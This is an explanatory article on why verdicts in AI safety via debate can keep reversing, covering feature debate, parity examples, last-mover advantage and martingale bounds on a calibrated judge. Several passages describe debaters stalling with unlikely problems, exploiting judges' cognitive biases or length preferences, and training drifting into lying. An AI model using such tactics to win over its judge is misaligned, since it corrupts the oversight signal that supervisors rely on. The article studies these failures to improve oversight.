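# Non-convergence in AI debate: when new arguments keep reversing the judge's verdict

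## What a debate is and what it means for it to settle

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems defend answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge decides which made the better case. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

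They listed a "lack of debate convergence" among the ways the method could fail. The judge may change sides after every new statement until the end, in which case the winner depends on where the debate stops.

### The rules of the game

In the simplest version, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole transcript and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Many experiments assign sides, however, because researchers want to see whether the correct side wins.

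The verdict matters because it becomes a training signal. A model debates itself, playing both sides, and reinforcement learning makes the winning behaviour more likely. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes one version. Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution. A weaker judge model then votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

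Once a system is trained, it can answer users' questions without a debate. Debate is therefore a way of teaching the system which answers to give, and a verdict that never settles damages that teaching.

### One path through a tree of arguments

The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving wrote that they had no guarantee that debate would reach optimal play or correct statements.

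Irving and colleagues use the running example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could reasonably have favoured Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again. Irving and colleagues expected such reversals, so their debate stops when a debater no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels sure.

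The possible arguments about the holiday form a tree, with the question at the root and a branch for each possible statement and reply. The full reason for preferring one answer is the whole tree, which is far too large to show anyone, so a debate follows a single path through it. That path can still be good evidence, because each debater picks the branch that best serves its side after allowing for the opponent's best reply. If Alaska had a fatal flaw and Bob were a strong debater, he would have steered the debate towards it. For the same reason, a novice can learn something from one game of Go between two champions by counting the score at the end, even without being able to assess a single move. This reasoning also explains why, unlike in ordinary conversation, Alice loses if she abandons Alaska halfway and proposes Hawaii. By switching, she concedes that her first answer could not stand.

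The argument has a mathematical form. Let H be a judge that reads a question q and a transcript, and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. With one statement x from Alice and one reply y from Bob, perfect play gives Alice the win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when she has some statement that survives every possible reply. Longer debates add more alternating quantifiers: there is an opening such that for every reply there is a rejoinder, and so on. Irving and colleagues showed that perfect debaters could in this way lead a judge with modest computing power (polynomial time) to the right answer on every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, and it is thought to be much larger than the class whose answers such a judge could check alone. Buhl, Pfau and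 colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, put the same hope in terms of cost. They imagine a process that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a judge consider every path. One debate between strong players should reach the same result for a tiny share of the work.

H applies only to the finished transcript, so reversals in the judge's opinion partway through do not affect the theorem. The number of statements does matter, because it is part of the formula and adding one more quantifier can change who wins. In the theorem, the length fits the problem, but in practice it has to fit the judge's time and patience. Irving and colleagues therefore asked that the number of statements be reasonably low and that, by the last statement, further argument would no longer sway the judge.

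### Credence, flips and settling

Suppose a question has two answers, A and B. Let b0 be the probability the judge gives A before the first statement (the judge's credence in A), and let b1, b2 and so on be the credence after each statement. The verdict is the answer the judge would give if the debate stopped there, which is A if the credence is above one half and B if it is below. At exactly one half, the previous verdict stands. A flip is a change of verdict from one statement to the next, so a fall in credence from 0.51 to 0.49 is a flip, but a much larger fall from 0.95 to 0.55 is not.

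A debate has settled on an answer when no further statement or series of statements available to either debater would change the verdict. This is a stronger condition than the verdict staying the same near the end of a transcript, since nobody may have made the decisive statement yet. Whether a debate has settled also depends on the debaters, because a stronger debater might immediately overturn a verdict that two weak debaters cannot change. The related proposal *AI safety via market making* defines convergence in terms of credences, as the point where no single further intervention would change the judge's probability much.

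Suppose Dana leaves home at five on a Friday, and the question is whether the train or a taxi will get her to the airport sooner. Alice argues for the train and Bob for the taxi. Everything they tell the judge is true.

| Statements so far | What the judge has just learned | Credence in the train | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the question and the two answers | b0 = 0.35 | Taxi |
| 1 | From Alice: in Friday traffic the drive takes 70 minutes, and the train takes 40 | b1 = 0.80 | Train |
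| 2 | From Bob: the railway has announced engineering work on the line for that day | b2 = 0.20 | Taxi |
| 3 | From Alice: the engineering work begins at ten in the evening | b3 = 0.75 | Train |
| 4 | From Bob: the station is a 25-minute walk away, and the next train after that leaves at 5:50 | b4 = 0.30 | Taxi |

Each of the four statements flips the judge's verdict, and each flip is a sensible response to a relevant point. The debate still hasn't settled, because Alice could point out that a tram stops outside Dana's door and would get her to the station in time for the 5:20 train, which arrives ten minutes before the taxi would.

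Irving and colleagues noted that researchers can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. Asking for probabilities also helps. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) collected them so that judges could express low confidence when they learned little from a debate. How often researchers ask matters as much. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer and a confidence score before the debate and again after all three rounds. This was enough to show whether debate corrected a mistaken belief, which was their question, but it misses any changes in between. Dana's judge starts and finishes with the taxi, so a before-and-after measurement would suggest that the debate had no effect on the judge.

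### Debaters who agree, and strategies that settle

Researchers also use "convergence" to mean that the debaters come to agree with each other. This use is common in work on multi-agent debate, where several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, often with no separate judge. The models tend to agree quickly. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that disagreement almost vanished within one round and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Based on control conditions, it attributes most of the collapse in disagreement to the models simply reconsidering, or conforming to the answers they saw.

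Agreement between models is weak evidence that their answer is correct. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), the models initially disagreed on 1,963 items, and by the third round they had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer for 469 of these (23.9%). In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), extending debates to twelve rounds made agreement more common, while changes of answer became rare. When groups that started split two to one became unanimous, they ended on the original majority's answer in 73–83% of cases, depending on the model. Much of this may be due to the majority's size, though the majority may also have had better arguments.

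Nobody expects the two sides of a zero-sum debate to agree. A debater who resigns has concluded only that the judge won't change the verdict, and may still not believe the opponent's answer.

The other meaning concerns training. Over many debates, the two players' strategies may approach an equilibrium, a state in which neither could raise its expected reward by changing its policy. Buhl and colleagues note that this equilibrium is over model weights, which fix how a system behaves in all debates, not over the moves in any one debate. Irving and colleagues worried that training could cycle, with both agents learning honesty and forgetting how to expose lies for lack of practice, until one starts lying again and wins. Kenton and colleagues found that, without a word limit, their critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every question because the judge favoured length.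 Limits of up to 150 words kept the two sides balanced but left the critic less room to explain itself.

From here on, settling refers to the verdict within a single debate, which can keep changing even when the debaters' strategies are stable. Two perfectly trained debaters might arrive at a stable pair of strategies that flips the judge at every turn, while two people with no training might bring a judge to a view that nothing further would change.

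### A settled verdict can be wrong

Stability and correctness are separate properties, and all four combinations occur. Suppose that in Dana's case the tram does make the train faster.

| | The verdict is right | The verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The verdict has settled** | The judge knows about the tram and picks the train, and Bob has nothing left that would change this | The judge distrusts railways so deeply that no statement from Alice would shift the verdict from the taxi |
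| **The verdict has not settled** | The debate stops after the third statement: the judge picks the train, but Bob's point about the walk would have reversed it | The debate stops after the fourth statement: the judge picks the taxi, but Alice's point about the tram would have reversed it |

A researcher who scores only final accuracy would count a debate in the bottom left cell as a success, although a limit one statement longer would have made it a failure. The top right cell is probably more dangerous in use, because a judge with a fixed prejudice gives no sign that anything is wrong, unlike one who keeps changing sides. Irving and colleagues worried that people would keep their existing beliefs whatever the debaters said.

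There is some evidence that AI judges are stable in this way. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had a language model judge debates on moral and other subjective questions. When different debaters argued the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time. The researchers suspected that its prior beliefs largely determined its verdicts. The figure is only indirect evidence about settling, because it compares separate debates rather than successive statements within one debate. And because the questions had no answer key, the researchers could measure the judge's consistency but not its accuracy. Debate is meant for questions where supervisors can't check the answer either, so it is tempting to treat a stable verdict as a correct one.

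### What an unsettled verdict does to training

If only the limit changes in Dana's debate, Alice wins when it allows one or three statements, and Bob wins when it allows two or four. A training process that rewards the winner would therefore reward position and timing. Debaters could learn to save their best point for the end, or to stall until they reach the limit. Neither would have much reason to open with the true answer, since the last statement would affect the verdict more than the choice of answer would.

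Speaking order affects results in practice. In the 2018 experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier. The honest player tried to make it guess right, and the liar tried to make it guess wrong. With six pixels, the honest player won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. When the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the gap shrank to 3 percentage points (90.4% against 87.4%). Carro and colleagues also found a bias towards the second speaker in their 2025 experiments when debaters took turns.

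Designers can make the game fair by randomising who goes first, or by having both sides write each round's statements at the same time, as Carro and colleagues did in 2026. But fairness doesn't make the reward signal reliable. If the last speaker wins and the speaking order is random, the reward is random too. With simultaneous statements, neither side speaks last, but the verdict can still depend on whether the debate runs for three rounds or four.

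*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses the advantage of speaking last to diagnose whether a debate tracks the truth. The paper argues that if swapping the order of speakers changes the payoffs substantially, the debate is probably far from doing so. In its extreme example, the question is whether a count is odd or even, and each fact revealed can swing a judge who reasons correctly from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other.

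## How each new argument can reverse the verdict

The odd-or-even question comes from a mathematical model that Kovařík and Carey built to study when honest answers win. In this model, every argument is true and the judge applies the rules of probability without error, yet the verdict can still change after every statement.

### A debate made of single facts

In Kovařík and Carey's model, called feature debate, a world is an endless list of features, each a number from 0 to 1. One feature might be whether a door is locked (1 for yes, 0 for no), and another might be how dark a certain pixel is. The question is what value some function f of the features takes, also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 when the true answer is yes and 0 when it is no, so a debater's answer amounts to a probability of yes.

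Both debaters know the value of every feature of the world, while the judge starts with only a prior, which gives the probability of each possible world. Each debater states an answer, and a random draw decides who speaks first. They then take turns, each revealing the value of one feature that has not yet been revealed. The judge updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising them given evidence. Each debater gets N statements, so the debate ends after 2N, the most the judge has the patience to hear.

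Suppose Alice answers a, Bob answers b, and the judge's final estimate of f is f̂. Alice then receives

|f̂ − b| − |f̂ − a|

and Bob receives the negative of this. Each debater gains by pulling the estimate towards its own answer and away from the opponent's. Lying would not pay, because the judge can check one feature per debate and the opponent would point to the false claim, so the model leaves lies out.

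The judge wrongly treats each revealed feature as if it had turned up by chance, when a debater chose it in order to win. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study a judge who allows for this. In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity, and asks two economists with opposite views for four supporting cases each. The politician believes that there are 40 cases and that they split 32 to 8, but doesn't know which way. Either economist can easily find four cases whichever way the split goes, so the politician can't learn which way it goes from the fact that both did.

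The politician can still find out which economist has more cases to choose from. One way is to publish a random ranking of all possible sets of four cases beforehand, then favour whoever submits the higher-ranked set. An economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets and one with 8 cases only 70, so this rule would pick the wrong side about 0.2% of the time. The rule works only if the politician commits to it in advance. The economists also submit their cases at the same time, so there is no series of verdicts to reverse.

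### Four switches and one light

Some stairwell lights have several switches, and moving any one of them turns the light on or off. If such a light is off when every switch is down, it is on exactly when an odd number of switches are up. This is a parity function, or xor, and Kovařík and Carey use it for what they call "unstable debates". Suppose all the switches are up, and Alice argues that the light is on while Bob argues that it is off. They can reveal the position of a switch or an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the carpet.

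If the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down, its credence that the light is on starts at 0.5 and stays there until the debaters have revealed every switch. This is because a single unseen switch leaves the light as likely to be on as off. When they reveal the last switch, the credence jumps to 0 or 1.

To get a judge who is confident and keeps changing sides, only the prior has to change. Suppose there are four switches and the judge thinks that each has a probability of 0.1 of being up, independently of the others. Write p(m) for the probability that an odd number of m unseen switches are up. With no unseen switches, p(0) = 0. Adding one more switch keeps the count as it was with probability 0.9 and changes it from odd to even, or from even to odd, with probability 0.1:

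p(m) = 0.9 × p(m − 1) + 0.1 × (1 − p(m − 1)).

This gives p(1) = 0.1, p(2) = 0.18, p(3) = 0.244 and p(4) = 0.295. Before anyone speaks, the judge's credence that the light is on is p(4). Once the judge sees that one switch is up, the light is on only if an even number of the other three are up, so the credence is 1 − 0.244 = 0.756. The remaining values follow in the same way.

| Switches revealed, all of them up | Credence in "on" (an odd number) | Verdict |
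|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.295 | Off |
| 1 | 0.756 | On |
| 2 | 0.18 | Off |
| 3 | 0.9 | On |
| 4 | 0 | Off |

The judge expects the unseen switches to be down, so its verdict is always the answer that would be right if they all were. Each time another switch turns out to be up, the verdict reverses. The swings in the judge's credence grow as the debate goes on, because it has less doubt when fewer switches are unseen. It is most confident that the light is on just before learning that it is off, and a rule that stopped the debate at a credence of 0.9 would end it on the wrong answer.

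Now suppose that all four switches are down. The judge starts with the same credence of 0.295 and the same verdict, but nothing either debater could reveal would change the verdict, so it has settled before the debate begins. The two cases look identical to the judge at the start, so the credence alone cannot show whether a verdict has settled.

A judge who accounts for how debaters select what to reveal can do worse here than one who overlooks it. Suppose the judge expects each debater to reveal a switch that is up whenever one is left. After the first such statement, the judge knows that at least one of the four is up, after the second that at least two are, and so on. The judge's credence in "on" starts at 0.295 and moves to 0.858, 0.069, 0.973 and finally 0, with larger swings than before. The question itself causes these reversals, because every switch affects the answer and the effect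 of each depends on all the others.

### The value of the last word

The table shows what happens if the debaters reveal every switch, but a debater who thinks ahead might not. Kovařík and Carey therefore ask what the judge will believe at the end if both sides play perfectly, and the answer depends on who speaks last. Let i₁, i₂ and so on be the features revealed in turn. If the debater who wants a high estimate speaks first, the final estimate is

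lower value = max over i₁, min over i₂, …, max over i₂ₙ₋₁, min over i₂ₙ of f̂.

The first speaker picks the feature that makes the estimate as high as possible, allowing for the second speaker's best reply, which makes it as low as possible, and so on to the end. If the debater who wants a low estimate speaks first, the order of the operations reverses:

upper value = min over i₁, max over i₂, …, min over i₂ₙ₋₁, max over i₂ₙ of f̂.

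The upper value is never below the lower one, which means that speaking second never hurts. Suppose Alice has a good plan for speaking first. If she speaks second instead, she can make the same statements one turn later. By then she has seen at least as much of Bob's case as the plan required, and the judge's final estimate depends only on which features have come out, not on their order. If Bob has already revealed a feature she meant to use, she can mention an irrelevant one, such as the carpet. She therefore does at least as well as she would have by speaking first, and often better, because Bob can't reply to her last statement.

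The gap between the two values measures the last-mover advantage. For the four switches, working backwards from the final statement gives these results:

| Total statements (2N) | Final credence in "on" if Bob speaks last | Final credence in "on" if Alice speaks last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.295 | 0.756 | 0.461 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.756 | 0.576 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The debaters don't reveal all four switches, although four statements would be enough to do so. Suppose that Bob has the last word and that two switches have been revealed, leaving the credence at 0.18. If Alice revealed the third, Bob would reveal the fourth and prove her wrong, so she talks about the carpet instead. When Alice has the last word, neither debater needs to mention a switch until the end. She then reveals one, which raises the credence from 0.295 to 0.756.

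The verdict in that second transcript depends entirely on the speaking order, but a researcher who counted flips would think the debate fairly stable, because there is only one, in the final statement. Perfect debaters may produce few visible reversals because each avoids making arguments that would allow the next reversal.

The advantage grows as the judge's prior becomes more lopsided. If the judge gives each switch only a 0.01 chance of being up, the gap in the four-statement debate rises from 0.576 to about 0.95. Kovařík and Carey note that in the extreme case the gap covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the last speaker can choose the outcome.

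### Swapping the speakers as a test

The gap affects accuracy because it determines which answers the debaters will give. An answer above the upper value is higher than any final estimate that perfect play can produce, so a debater would do better to lower it. Likewise, a debater would do better to raise an answer below the lower value. All answers between the two values are equally good on average. For example, suppose Alice answers 0.7 and Bob answers 0.3 in a four-statement debate. If she speaks last, the estimate ends at 0.756 and she receives 0.456 − 0.056 = 0.4. If he speaks last, it ends at 0.18 and she loses 0.4. The last speaker always gains the distance between the two answers, but the speaking order is drawn at random, so each debater's gains and losses cancel on average.

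Perfect debaters may therefore give any answer between the lower and upper values. Wherever the true value lies, at least one end of this interval is half the gap or more away from it, so the worst-case error is at least half the gap. It equals half the gap only when the true value is exactly in the middle. In the four-statement debate, half the gap is 0.288, but the light is off, so the true value is 0 and the worst-case error is 0.756.

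The order-reversal test that Kovařík and Carey proposed relies on this link between the gap and the error. The test needs no answer key, so it is attractive for questions that supervisors cannot check, but it needs debaters who give different answers. If both answered 0.5, their payoffs would be zero in either order, however large the gap.

A small difference also doesn't prove that the verdict is accurate. Suppose the question is whether all ten doors of a building are locked, the judge gives each door an even chance of being locked, and all ten are locked. With five statements per side, the honest debater can show that five doors are locked, which raises the credence that all ten are locked from about 0.001 to about 0.03. The opponent's statements are about the windows and don't change this credence. The result is the same whoever speaks first, and the verdict never flips, but it is wrong.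 Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) partially tests order reversal. Suttle and Lillis gave language models 15 legal cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, along with arguments that two other models had written for the opposing parties. Changing which party came first changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge model. The 58% came from a small model, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, which chose the party shown first 51% of the time. That average suggests no bias towards either position, even though most of the individual verdicts changed with the order. Some of this is noise, since the same model gave its usual answer only 72% of the time when it saw no arguments. For almost all the judge models, though, reversing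 the order caused substantially more variation than asking again without arguments.

Suttle and Lillis rearranged finished texts, so neither side could adapt its case to what the other had said. Their result is about how the order of the texts affects a judge, whereas the last-mover advantage in feature debate comes from choosing the final statement after seeing everything else. To measure that advantage, researchers would have to rerun the debate with the speakers swapped. In 2026, Carro and colleagues balanced the order by swapping the arguments, which turned 100 questions into 200 debates. This stops position from favouring one side overall, but it tests stability only if someone also compares the two versions of each debate.

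Real judges may also favour whoever speaks first. Kovařík and Carey's ideal judge gives a fact the same weight wherever it appears, but they acknowledge that people may be influenced by anchoring, the tendency to judge later information by what came first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested rhetoric designed to exploit anchoring and three other biases, using debates about detective stories and 369 human judges. Across all four biases, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the rhetoric. The estimate for anchoring alone was 9.2 points, but its confidence interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4, so the effect may be zero. The AI judge in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* leaned towards the second speaker. A difference between the two speaking orders could therefore come from the judge's habits as well as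 from having the last word, and the test cannot separate them.

### How many statements are enough

The gap in the four-switch debate grows as the limit rises from two statements to six, then disappears at eight. With eight, each debater has four statements and can reveal every switch alone. Bob does so, the judge learns that the light is off, and Alice cannot rebut this. Kovařík and Carey prove the general result in Proposition 9, which states that if f depends on at most N features, a debate with N statements per side leads perfect debaters to the true answer. Either debater can show the judge all the relevant facts, so the lower and upper values both equal the truth.

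Proposition 10 shows that this guarantee can fail as soon as f depends on N + 1 features, one more than a single debater can reveal. On some questions, the error then reaches 1, the maximum, in the worst world. The proof uses questions like the one about the locked doors. On other questions, the expected error is ½, and the proof uses parity again, with an even prior. With N + 1 switches, either debater can hold the credence at 0.5 by leaving one switch unmentioned. The best answer for both debaters is then 0.5, but the light is either on or off, so the error is ½ in every world.

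The two propositions count what one debater can reveal alone, because the other may refuse to help. Six statements are more than enough to reveal all four switches, but with perfect play, a six-statement limit still allows a final credence of 0.9 in the wrong answer. A slightly longer debate can therefore be less accurate, and an experiment that tried only two, four and six statements would wrongly suggest that length was the problem.

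A verdict can keep flipping forever only if there are infinitely many relevant arguments. The verdict in the four-switch debate can flip at most four times, because facts about anything else, such as the carpets, are irrelevant. More generally, if f depends on K features, the verdict can flip at most K times. The model also allows questions that depend on infinitely many features, and for those the verdict might never settle. In practice, a debate with finitely many relevant arguments can also fail to settle if they outlast the judge's patience. A dispute about one clause of a short contract may run out of relevant facts within an hour, but one about the effects of a new dam could keep producing them for years.

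A large supply of arguments doesn't make flips inevitable either. If each argument counts for the same amount whatever else the judge has heard, as in a list of pros and cons, the order of speaking doesn't matter. Parity is at the other extreme, because each switch reverses the meaning of all the others.

### Problems that have fixes

A debater who is losing can also try to use up the limit. Kovařík and Carey model this by attaching an "unlikely problem" and an "equally unlikely fix" to an ordinary question. Take any question f and two unrelated features, x and y. The function S(x, y) is 0 if x = 1 and y is not 1, and 1 otherwise. The new question asks for f × S, where x = 1 is the problem and y = 1 is the fix. The judge thinks x could be any number from 0 to 1, so it assigns zero probability to x being exactly 1, and multiplying by S doesn't change its first estimate.

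Suppose that estimate is 0.8 in favour of the true answer. The dishonest debater reveals that x = 1. A fix seems as unlikely to the judge as the problem did, so the estimate drops to 0. The honest debater then has to reveal that y = 1, which restores it to 0.8. Each debater has used a statement, with no overall change in the estimate. In Dana's example, the engineering work on the railway line was the problem, and the news that it would start only in the evening was the fix.

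On a graph of the judge's credence, stalling can look just like the parity debate. But each switch in the parity debate is part of the answer, and a judge who missed one could not know whether the light was on. When a debater stalls, each problem and its fix cancel out, so a judge who heard neither would lose nothing. The danger is that the limit falls between the two and the judge hears only the problem.

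A single problem can also take several statements to fix. Kovařík and Carey describe problems with a k-part fix, where the estimate recovers only after the honest debater reveals every part. If each side has five statements and the honest debater needs three for the main case, one problem with a three-part fix brings the total to six, and the honest debater loses. The verdict stays wrong and unchanged until the fix is complete, so stalling does not always make the verdict flip. Proposition 9 still applies, but every possible problem and every part of its fix add to the number of features the question depends on, and therefore to the debate length needed to guarantee a true verdict.

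### Unlikely worlds and mistaken judges

In an online discussion of the model, one critic argued that these failures are weak evidence about the debates that Irving and colleagues had in mind. In the 2018 proposal, a single line of argument can stand for a whole tree of arguments because each side could have challenged any claim along the way. In feature debate, the judge learns only from the facts that the debaters reveal, and so learns nothing from the unspoken branches. If debaters could make claims about groups of switches and challenge each other's claims, the parity question would become easy, because they could keep halving the group they disagreed about. Kovařík agreed that his examples would then no longer be difficult. He had meant them as simple illustrations of general problems. He expected other protocols to have difficult questions of their own, because there is probably a limit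 to how long an argument any debater can convey to a given judge.

The critic also saw no problem with the judge who stays at 0.5, since the debate has neither helped nor misled this judge. Kovařík's measure of error is stricter because he had in mind a user who starts with no firm opinion, is convinced by the outcome and then acts on it. He accepted that comparing the judge's belief before and after the debate was a reasonable alternative, and that the choice of measure depends on the use. By that comparison, the debate with an even prior is harmless, but the one with a skewed prior can still do damage. If the skewed debate stops after three switches, the judge's credence in the wrong answer has risen from 0.295 to 0.9.

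The critic thought it reasonable for the judge to be constantly surprised, and so keep changing sides, in a very surprising world. The judge estimates that all four switches are up in one stairwell out of 10,000. If the debaters reveal everything, the verdict flips once for each switch that is up. By the judge's estimate, no switches are up in 65.6% of stairwells, one is up in 29.2%, and the average is 0.4. A method of supervision that goes wrong once in 10,000 cases might be acceptable.

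Kovařík granted the point for judges whose priors are accurate, but added that a judge with a wrong prior can oscillate in typical worlds too. Suppose the judge still gives each switch a 0.1 chance of being up, when the real figure is 0.9. All four switches are then up in 65.6% of stairwells, and the average number of flips rises from 0.4 to 3.6. The judge calculates as before and is wrong only about how often the next fact will reverse its conclusion, which seems an easy mistake on an unfamiliar subject.

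The critic answered that every method of aligning AI has to assume people are right about some things, since nobody could learn what people want from people who were wrong about everything. That is true, but one mistaken belief is enough to keep the stairwell judge changing sides. Over many debates, the judge's swings would at least give evidence of this belief, because a calibrated judge's credence can swing only so much on average.

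## How often a well-calibrated judge can change its mind

A judge who expects to be more confident after the next statement should be more confident already. Suppose a judge's credence in answer A is 0.6 and Bob, who is arguing against A, is about to speak. The judge thinks Bob is equally likely to make a weak point, which would raise the credence to 0.9, or a strong one, which would lower it to 0.3. These values average 0.6, so the current credence already accounts for both possibilities. If they averaged 0.7, the judge's credence should already be 0.7.

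Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Its expected next value always equals its present value:

E[bₜ₊₁ | everything heard so far] = bₜ.

If a judge follows Bayes' rule and has accurate expectations about what it will hear, its credence is a martingale. The judge can still change its mind, but the possible rises and falls in its credence must cancel out on average.

### A limit on total movement

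This property limits how much the credence can move over a whole debate. Let the judge's uncertainty be b(1 − b), which is 0 when the judge is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when b is one half. To measure movement, square each change in credence. A little algebra then gives, for any single statement,

(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ)² = [bₜ(1 − bₜ) − bₜ₊₁(1 − bₜ₊₁)] + (2bₜ − 1)(bₜ − bₜ₊₁).

The square brackets contain the fall in uncertainty. The last term averages zero, because bₜ − bₜ₊₁ averages zero whatever the judge has heard so far. The expected squared change therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Over a debate of n statements, the intermediate uncertainties cancel, which leaves

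E[sum of squared changes] = b₀(1 − b₀) − E[bₙ(1 − bₙ)] ≤ b₀(1 − b₀) ≤ 0.25.

If a single statement moves the judge's probability by 0.5 or more, it adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared changes. A calibrated judge therefore has at most one such swing per debate on average, however long the debate is. A judge who starts at 0.5 and learns the answer from the first statement has exactly one.

Small changes use up much less of this allowance. A move from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the verdict but adds only 0.0004, so there is room for hundreds of them. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give an example in which two politicians take turns, and each turn carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a gaffe that loses that politician the election. An observer should slightly favour whoever has just got through a turn safely, because the other goes next. The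 favourite therefore changes every turn, with the credence moving between 0.49975 and 0.50025. More than 90% of the time, this goes on for at least 100 turns. Every change is correct, but a raw count of flips would make the observer look indecisive.

A calibrated judge can still exceed the limit. Augenblick and Rabin also describe someone who bases each credence on only the latest piece of evidence. Suppose the two answers are equally likely at first and each statement points to the right one with probability 0.75, independently of the others. A judge who considers only the latest statement then always has a credence in A of 0.75 or 0.25, and answers that it rates at 0.75 are right three-quarters of the time. But successive statements point to different answers 37.5% of the time, so the judge never settles, however long the debate continues. Over 20 statements, it flips about seven times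 on average, and the squared changes in its credence add up to an average of 1.84.

People may have a milder form of the same fault. In *Base-Rate Neglect*, Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) model people who give too little weight to what they already believe, and find that their beliefs come to reflect the most recent evidence. The limit holds only if the judge's credence is right given everything it has heard, and the rest of this section uses "calibrated" in this stronger sense.

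### Full rises and the final credence

A credence can also travel a long way in small steps. Joseph Doob, an American mathematician, proved a result that limits this too, known as the upcrossing inequality. Choose a low level l and a high level h, and count one full rise each time the credence goes from below l to above h, however many statements that takes. For a calibrated judge,

expected number of full rises ≤ l / (h − l).

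With levels of 0.25 and 0.75, this is at most 0.5 per debate. The same limit applies to full falls, since a fall in the credence in A is a rise in the credence in B.

The proof uses an imaginary ticket that pays 1 if A is the right answer and whose price is the judge's credence in A. A trader buys one ticket whenever the price drops below l and sells it once the price is above h. Each full rise earns at least h − l. If the debate ends while the trader still holds a ticket, the trader loses at most l, having paid less than that for it. Because the price is a martingale, no trading strategy makes a profit on average. The expected gains from full rises therefore can't exceed l, and dividing by h − l gives the inequality.

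A well-calibrated judge's credence should rarely make more than one full rise, from below 0.25 to above 0.75. When the credence is below 0.25, the chance that it will ever get above 0.75 is at most one in three, because a higher chance would already put the credence above 0.25. The chance of a full fall, from above 0.75 to below 0.25, is also at most one in three. Two full rises require a rise, a fall and another rise, so they should happen in at most one debate in 27.

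Doob's convergence theorem follows from the inequality. A credence that never approached a limit would cross the gap between some pair of levels infinitely often, but the expected number of crossings is finite for every pair. So with probability 1, a calibrated judge's credence converges to some final value as the debate continues.

That value need not be correct. If the debaters only ever discuss the carpet, the stairwell judge's credence stays where it started. A calibrated judge whose credence ends at 0.9 will be wrong one time in ten, even if the debaters have nothing left to say. The limit is certain to be right only if the debate eventually reveals everything that determines the answer. The theorem also doesn't limit how long convergence takes, and a credence can stay still for a thousand statements before it jumps. If the limit is exactly one half, the verdict can keep flipping forever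 as the credence moves back and forth across one half in smaller and smaller steps.

### Testing a judge without an answer key

Augenblick and Rabin turned the link between movement and uncertainty into a test. For each change in credence, they calculate (2bₜ − 1)(bₜ − bₜ₊₁), the amount by which movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty. This is positive when the credence moves towards one half and negative when it moves further away. For a well-calibrated judge, the average over many changes should be close to zero. Like the order-reversal test, this one needs no answer key, and the researcher doesn't have to know how strong the evidence was.

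On the parity path, where all four switches are up, the squared changes sum to about 1.87, roughly nine times the initial uncertainty of 0.21. This large sum is not evidence against the judge, who made no mistake and got a kind of stairwell that occurs once in 10,000. When all four switches are down, the sum is about 0.02, and the average over every kind of stairwell is 0.21, as it should be. Anyone who searches thousands of debates for the most erratic one will find a sum this far above the average even if the judge is perfect.

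A single path can still suggest that a judge is miscalibrated. If a calibrated judge starts at one half and eventually learns the answer, the squared changes in its probability sum to more than 5 at most 5% of the time, because otherwise the sum would average more than 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the same 5% limit holds for a cutoff of about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the lowest such cutoff is nearer 1.31. They also show that no such cutoff exists for too little movement, since a perfectly rational observer can reach the answer in many tiny steps.

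An average over many debates is much more informative. Suppose the switches are really up 90% of the time and the judge still assumes 10%. If the debaters reveal every switch, the squared changes average about 1.69 per debate, eight times what they should be. A couple of dozen debates would be more than enough to show that something was wrong.

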